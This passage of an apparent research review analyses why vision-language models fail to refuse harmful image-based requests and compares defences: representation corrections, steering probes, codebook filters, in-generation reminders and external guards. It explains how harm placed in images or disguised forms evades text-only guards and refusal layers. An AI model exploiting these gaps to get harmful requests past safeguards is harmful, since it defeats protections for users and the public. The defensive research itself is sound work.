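Comparing how well the two corrections work doesn't settle which account is right. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, ShiftDC reduced average ASR from 54.5% to 29.2% and ReGap reduced it to 27.5%, so correcting either part of the shift helped about equally. In the smaller models, ReGap did better, and ShiftDC ruined their understanding of audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the MMAU audio test fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. This damage is a good reason not to use ShiftDC in those models, but it could occur even if the account behind ShiftDC is right.

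In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reject Zou and colleagues' explanation and argue that the model recognises the harm but the image moves it into a state where it doesn't refuse. They also criticise the evidence for Zou and colleagues' explanation, which came from requests whose harmful words had been replaced by an image. A model may answer such a request because of the new wording, or because a picture can't easily convey something abstract such as fraud.

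They therefore kept the harmful words in the text and added an image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other VLMs, the hidden states formed three separate groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about legality or risk. To isolate what changes between refusing and answering, they defined

d = average h of answered harmful requests − average h of refused harmful requests

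with d scaled to length 1, and measured how far adding the image moved each request along d. Requests that the model answered had moved further than those it refused, and harmless ones had hardly moved. Some of this follows from the definition, since d points from refused to answered requests. But the pattern also held on datasets that they had not used to calculate d. Pushing refused requests along d made the model answer 68% to 80% of them, so the direction does affect refusal.

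Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes the movement along d when that movement makes up a large enough share of the total shift. They compared it with the two earlier corrections in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful text with a related picture and printed keywords. The first three columns give ASR in per cent, and MM-Vet tests ordinary visual skills.

| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet score |
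|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 32.1 |
| CMRM (shift caused by a meaningless image) | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 15.3 |
| ShiftDC (movement from harmful towards harmless) | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 30.0 |
| JRS-Rem (movement from refused towards answered) | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 |

JRS-Rem had an advantage on HADES because the examples for d came from it, but it also did best on the other two. CMRM did far worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where it lowered the same model's scores by less than 3 points on either measure of general ability. Comparisons need some caution when researchers run a competitor's method on new data.

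The larger difficulty is that in Wei and colleagues' main experiments, the typed request stated the harm, so the model could recognise it without understanding the picture. Zou and colleagues' account concerns requests in which only the image reveals the harm, and Wei and colleagues have less evidence about those. They did find warnings in some of the answers, but JRS-Rem was less effective on the implicit version of HADES in LLaVA-1.5, where it lowered ASR from 67.0% to 35.3%. Both accounts could be right about the kind of request they each cover.

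### Signals from before the refusal layers

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied innocently worded requests that become harmful only when paired with an image. In a pilot test, the model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text contained the harm and 53.3% of the time when the image did.

Researchers read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed not to have noticed the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to what was in the image but raised no concern. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. That reply doesn't quite fit either of the rival accounts, that the image hides the harmful content or that the model recognises a harmful request but fails to refuse it. The model recognised the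 gun, but nothing in the reply suggests that it recognised the request as harmful.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the layers involved in refusal attend too little to visual signs of danger. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while image tokens with harmful content received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These shares aren't directly comparable because they depend on how much of each input is harmful. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word out of ten would get 10% and ten harmful image tokens out of 500 would get 2%, so both figures could be above an even share.

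Their steering experiment is more informative. They took the average hidden state of harmful text requests that the model had refused, subtracted the average for risky image requests that it had answered, and added the difference to the hidden states of the risky image requests. Directions computed this way in what they call the refusal layers (19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B) made the model more likely to refuse both risky and harmless requests. At layer 16, slightly earlier, the direction had a much larger effect on the risky requests. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, with a selective direction at layer 15 and refusal layers from 20 onwards.

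They then froze the model's weights and trained the selected direction to keep its effect on risky requests but lose it on harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, unsafe replies on SIUO, a benchmark where neither the text nor the image is harmful alone, fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. Its MM-Vet score held steady, although the harmless training examples came from MM-Vet. Its score on MME, a separate visual test, also hardly changed.

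This suggests that earlier layers mark a request as risky and later layers turn that into a refusal. The earlier layers would mark harmful text reliably, but harmful images much less often. D'Incà and colleagues' text direction also produced the most refusals of unsafe images at layer 16 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. By that layer, text and images therefore seem to share some signal of harm that the remaining layers can use.

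The model could still have separate detectors for text and images, in the image encoder or the first 15 or so layers, that feed the same refusal direction.

Researchers could test whether a model's ordinary refusals of images depend on the text direction by removing that direction and counting how many harmful images the model still refuses. If the model kept most of its refusals of images but not of text, it would have to be refusing images through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the text direction. In their safety-neuron study, Li and colleagues also removed directions, but they calculated one set from text and another from images.

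## What defences reveal by where they act

A defence that works at a particular point in a model does not show that the model already had a safety mechanism there. The defence may have added one, just as a new alarm may protect a window that had none before.

A defence can succeed in at least three ways. It can add a mechanism the model lacked, or restore one that wasn't responding, which is how Li and colleagues explain their security tensors. It can also make the model refuse more requests of all kinds. For example, *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety prompt called AdaShield on MiniGPTv2-7B. The prompt lowered the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from 18% to zero, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions from 12% to 76%.

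A defence can also act somewhere other than where the weakness appears. The layer-wise training for encoder layers changed only the language model, and ReGap measures at one layer but applies its correction at every layer.

### Safety training without images

Earlier work had found that text-only safety training protected VLMs at least as well as training on image-text pairs. If images had their own safety mechanism, text-only training should do little to protect against harmful images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, traced the finding to the benchmarks, where the typed question usually reveals the harm in the image. One benchmark pairs a picture about gambling with a question about setting up a gambling site. In four benchmarks, when a guard model classified an image-text pair as harmful, it classified the text alone as harmful at least 97% of the time.

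Their own benchmark, VLSBench, has 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question sounds innocent and the risk depends on the image. One pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about how much to use for fast results. GPT-4o labels replies as safe if they refuse the request or warn the user. The table gives the percentage of safe replies after fine-tuning on example replies.

| Model | Training | SafeBench (text gives away the harm) | VLSBench (text doesn't) | MM-Vet score (visual skills) |
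|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.6 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | 96.4 | 14.0 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image-text pairs | 99.2 | 21.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.2 | 13.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 98.8 | 67.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image-text pairs | 100.0 | 78.4 | 30.3 |

Text-only training appears sufficient on SafeBench, but on VLSBench it does worse than two more elaborate methods that trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on images and text. Those methods reached 27.0% and 35.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training with images is preferable when the text doesn't reveal the harm. But the methods used different training data, so the images may not explain the whole gap.

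Safety training without images raised Qwen2-VL's rate of safe replies on VLSBench by 54 percentage points, while training with images raised it by 65. The gain from training without images would be hard to explain if the model handled harm in images through an entirely separate mechanism.

The training may simply have made the model more cautious, which would be easier to explain. VLSBench can't measure over-refusal because it has no harmless pairs. On 500 of its pairs, adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safe replies from 6.6% to 44.5%, more than any of the training methods did, without giving the model a new way to detect harm. Training with images also lowered Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score by 23 points, compared with 7 for text-only training.

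Hu and colleagues also replaced the images in 200 pairs with captions. Safe replies rose from 16.0% to 22.5% in Qwen2-VL but fell from 17.0% to 11.5% in InternVL2.5-8B. These models seem to have trouble connecting an innocent question with a risky scene, whether the scene is shown or described. If the main obstacle were the image format, captions should have helped more. When Qwen2-VL got the question alone, 29.5% of its replies counted as safe, although the input no longer contained anything harmful. Some of those refusals may have pointed out that there was no picture.

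### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, sorted defences by their effect on harmful and harmless requests. They asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would answer or refuse each request and took the probability it gave to refusing. They distinguish two effects, which they call mechanisms:

- **Safety shift:** the model becomes more likely to refuse all requests.
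- **Harmfulness discrimination:** the gap between harmful and harmless requests widens.

Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A safety shift might raise these rates to 60% and 40%, which leaves the gap at 20 points. Better discrimination might raise the refusal rate for harmful requests to 60% and leave the other at 10%.

Safety reminders and safety fine-tuning mostly produced a shift. Rewriting the request, for example by adding a caption or an analysis of the user's intention, mostly improved discrimination. Neither effect corresponds to a place in the network. A shift, for instance, can come from a reminder in the input or from fine-tuning the weights.

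The researchers then tested defences alone and together on the models' replies. These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. MOSSBench tests whether models are oversensitive to harmless requests.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful blocked | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful blocked | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 98 | 14 | 97 |
| Reminder to be responsible | 12 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
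| Fine-tuning | 20 | 95 | 50 | 88 |
| Intention analysis | 7 | 98 | 20 | 99 |
| Reminder and fine-tuning | 56 | 93 | 61 | 72 |
| Reminder and intention analysis | 36 | 97 | 51 | 86 |
| Reminder and caption in place of image | 96 | 25 | 93 | 16 |

Long and colleagues recommend pairing a defence that shifts refusals with one that improves discrimination. Pairing a reminder with intention analysis preserved more harmless answers. But on MM-SafetyBench, pairing the reminder with fine-tuning, both of which produce a shift, blocked 20 points more of the harmful requests and answered only 4 points fewer of the harmless ones. The last combination blocked almost all requests, harmful or not.

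Defences that block more when combined do not necessarily work through independent mechanisms. On MM-SafetyBench, the reminder alone blocked 12% and fine-tuning alone blocked 20%. If they had acted independently, they would have blocked about 30% together (1 − 0.88 × 0.80), but they blocked 56%.

A single mechanism could produce this result. Suppose a model refuses whenever a danger signal exceeds 5, a request produces a signal of 2, and each defence adds 2. Either defence alone raises the signal to 4, which isn't enough, but both together raise it to 6. If many requests were like this, the two defences together would be far more effective than if they worked independently.

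Combining two similar reminders had the opposite result. Alone, the reminder to be responsible blocked 12% of requests and a set of example refusals blocked 15%. Together they blocked only 18%, less than the 25% expected from independent defences, which suggests they blocked many of the same requests. Neither result shows whether the model's own safety mechanisms are independent, because the researchers added defences and didn't disable any part of the model.

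### Four defences at different points

Defences inside or alongside the network act at several points between the image and the finished answer. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues) adds a check to the image features. *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoSteer, which reads one layer of the language model and then changes its output. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in the choice of each word. The Safety Reminder checks the answer at intervals while the model is writing it.

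The table gives percentages before and after each defence. The ASRs for Q-MLLM are calculated from its defence success rates.

| Defence | Model | Harmful test | ASR | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM | LLaVA-1.5 compared with Q-MLLM-7B | Harmful images | 99.0 → 24.1 | 0 → 3.6 |
| AutoSteer | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Harmful images | 70.6 → 0.0 | – |
| SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 37.6 → 30.4 | 15.8 → 14.0 |
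| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 15.1 → 1.8 | 21.3 → 15.4 |
| Safety Reminder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 72.1 → 3.9 | 0.5 → 1.8 |
| Safety Reminder | Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 4.6 |

These figures are not comparable enough across studies to rank the locations. The ASR for undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench was 35% in the Q-MLLM study, 38% in SafeSteer, 72% in Safety Reminder and 94% in the study by Long and colleagues. The studies scored replies differently, and some used only part of the benchmark. These differences affect the ASR more than some of the defences do. The studies also took their harmless inputs from different collections.

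### A mechanism added to the image features

Besides patch features, the image encoder in LLaVA-type models produces a vector that summarises the whole image. The model normally discards the summary. Q-MLLM uses it to screen images:

1. Training produces a codebook of 128 reference vectors.
2. The system matches a small set of labelled images to their nearest reference vectors.
3. If over 60% of the images matched to a reference vector belong to one harmful category, that vector gets the category's label.
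4. A new image that matches a labelled vector triggers an immediate refusal, and the language model never processes it.

For example, if 50 images match one reference vector and 40 of them show guns, the system will refuse every later image that matches that vector.

Comparison with undefended models shows that a working defence may reveal little about the original network. SafeCLIP, an earlier filter that uses the encoder's summary without this extra training, blocked 66.8% of the harmful images. The encoder therefore already contained much of the information needed to identify them, but LLaVA-1.5 avoided a toxic reply for only 1.0%. A model built with Q-MLLM has a separate visual defence because its developers added a mechanism that turns this information into a refusal.

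Q-MLLM's usefulness is harder to judge. The harmful categories include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, so refusing to describe a bottle of wine counts as a success. The 3.6% false-positive rate comes from neutral images and doesn't include such refusals.

Q-MLLM also replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 reference vectors. Its average defence success rate against jailbreaks was 98.4%, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute its success against harmful content embedded directly in images to a loss of detail. A model that can't make out a harmful request won't comply with it, even if it doesn't recognise the harm.

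### Reading at layer 20, acting at the output

AutoSteer chooses a layer by comparing pairs of similar inputs, one safe and one toxic. For each pair it calculates the difference in hidden states:

δ = h(toxic) − h(safe)

The layer's score is the average cosine similarity between the differences from separate pairs, so it is high when the change from safe to toxic has a consistent direction. The best layer was 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 24 in Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model.

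A small classifier reads the chosen layer. If it estimates at least a 50% chance of harm, AutoSteer adjusts the vectors that the model uses to score possible output words, to make a refusal more likely. AutoSteer therefore detects harm at layer 20 but intervenes after the last layer. The defence could work even if LLaVA-OneVision itself never used the signal at layer 20.

The classifiers reveal more than the defence does about how the model handles text and images. In LLaVA-OneVision, the classifiers at layers 4 and 8 worked when the text was harmful but failed when only the image was. Those at layers 16 and 20 worked in both cases, even though the harm in their training examples was stated in the text. This suggests that harmful text and harmful images produce a shared signal by the middle of the network. However, the harmful and harmless test inputs came from different collections, so the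 classifiers may partly have detected other differences between them.

No layer of Chameleon allowed reliable detection of harm that appeared only in images. AutoSteer lowered the attack success rate against Chameleon from 51.6% to 18.8% for harmful text, but only from 52.0% to 43.7% for harmful images. When AutoSteer adjusted every output without consulting its classifier, the rate for images fell to 29.3%. Chameleon could therefore refuse more of the harmful images, but the classifier was failing to trigger the intervention.

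AutoSteer did not change LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on two tests of ordinary questions. This suggests that it did not damage the model's general abilities, but the tests are a weak check for over-refusal because few of their questions sound alarming.

### Choosing safer words

SafeSteer takes several likely next words from the model, calculates the hidden state that each would produce, and uses a probe to favour the safer ones. It also changes the hidden state of any request it classifies as harmful by adding a vector based on the difference between harmful images and harmful text. The vector is meant to give images the benefit of the stronger safety training for text. However, the printed formula adds the image average minus the text average, which would move a request further from text. This may be a misprint.

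The ASRs for harmful pictures in MM-SafetyBench show how the two parts combine, in per cent:

| Model | Neither part | Probe only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.04 | 3.11 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.69 | 5.09 | 4.92 | 0.95 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, either part alone has nearly the full effect, but in Qwen3-VL neither has much effect without the other. The same parts act at the same points in both models, so whether two defences look redundant or complementary depends on the model as well as on where they act.

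SafeSteer also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so a general increase in caution can't explain its results. But Zeng and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a defence that changes word choice could make those phrases rarer without making the answers more helpful. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 57.5 to 52.2, while Qwen3-VL's rose from 46.6 to 56.0.

### Late in the answer is not deep in the network

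Tang and colleagues noticed that VLMs sometimes begin to answer a harmful request and only later warn about it. They call this "delayed safety awareness". When they allowed longer answers, the expressions of refusal or concern came increasingly towards the end.

This delay is different from the one in HiddenDetect, where refusal words emerged at deeper layers before the model had written anything. A language model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so a warning's position near the end of an answer doesn't indicate which layers produced it. For example, layer 5 at the 200th token is late in the answer but early in the network.

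Tang and colleagues suggest that the model gradually turns the image's content into text as it writes, which makes the harm easier to recognise. This would fit a safety mechanism that responds better to words than to pictures. But both datasets put the harm in images, so the same delay might also occur with harmful text. The delay may also occur simply because models tend to end risky answers with a warning.

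The Safety Reminder is designed to trigger the warning earlier. Every 16 tokens, a classifier uses the final layer to estimate the probability of harm. If the estimate is above 90%, the system inserts four vectors after the text written so far. These vectors were trained to make the model stop after the beginning of a harmful answer and continue normally after the beginning of a harmless one.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same four vectors lowered the attack success rate from 72.1% to 3.9% on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the images, and from 76.3% to 4.3% on VLSafe, where it is in the text. This shows that one intervention can trigger refusals for both, but not that the model detects both in the same way, because the answer itself may contain the harm in words by the time the intervention acts.

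The classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 14% of harmless prompts in a separate test of LLaVA-1.5. Yet the model refused only 1.8% of harmless questions on MM-Vet. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap suggests that the inserted vectors often let the model answer harmless questions that the classifier has wrongly flagged.

### Guards outside the model

Guards are separate layers in the engineering sense. In *Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested five input guards with two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They presented each of 100 harmful requests in eleven disguised forms, five as text and six as images, and counted an attack as successful if *any* form worked, which is a stricter test than averaging over the forms. With the best single guard in front of each model, each form succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time on average,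 but at least one form succeeded for 66% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 82% of those to InternVL3.

Four of the guards read only text. They blocked none of the requests rendered as images, because the text that came with the images was harmless. The researchers then had the VLM transcribe each image and restate the request in plain language for the guard. With this step added, the guards blocked 67% to 90% of the requests. In another version, the researchers also screened the transcribed text before the VLM restated it.

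These are the results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent. Without a guard, the ASR was 89% and over-refusal 25.8%.

| Guard | ASR: guard alone | ASR: content recovered | ASR: screened again | Over-refusal: guard alone | Over-refusal: content recovered | Over-refusal: screened again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
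| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

None of the 30 configurations (five guards, two models and three versions) brought the ASR to 40% or below while keeping over-refusal under 70%. The lowest ASR in any configuration was 43%. Combining one guard with a defence that paraphrases requests lowered the ASR to 30%, but over-refusal was 84%.

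Over-refusal would probably be lower in everyday use, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke it. Each ASR has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so small differences between guards mean little.

In the study, a blocked request always gets the same fixed reply, which distinguishes the guard's refusals from the model's. Qwen2.5-VL's 25.8% over-refusal rate without a guard comes from the network itself. A guard that reads only text protects only that type of input, so filters can provide separate defences for separate inputs even when the model behind them has no such separation.

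Recovering the hidden content makes the guard less separate from the model, because the guard then relies on the VLM it protects to transcribe the image and restate the request. A mistake by the VLM can therefore make the guard miss a harmful request. With LlamaGuard-3, screening only the restated requests raised the attack success rate from 66% to 78%. The guard had flagged most harmful requests written as code, but it missed most of them once the VLM had restated them in plain language.
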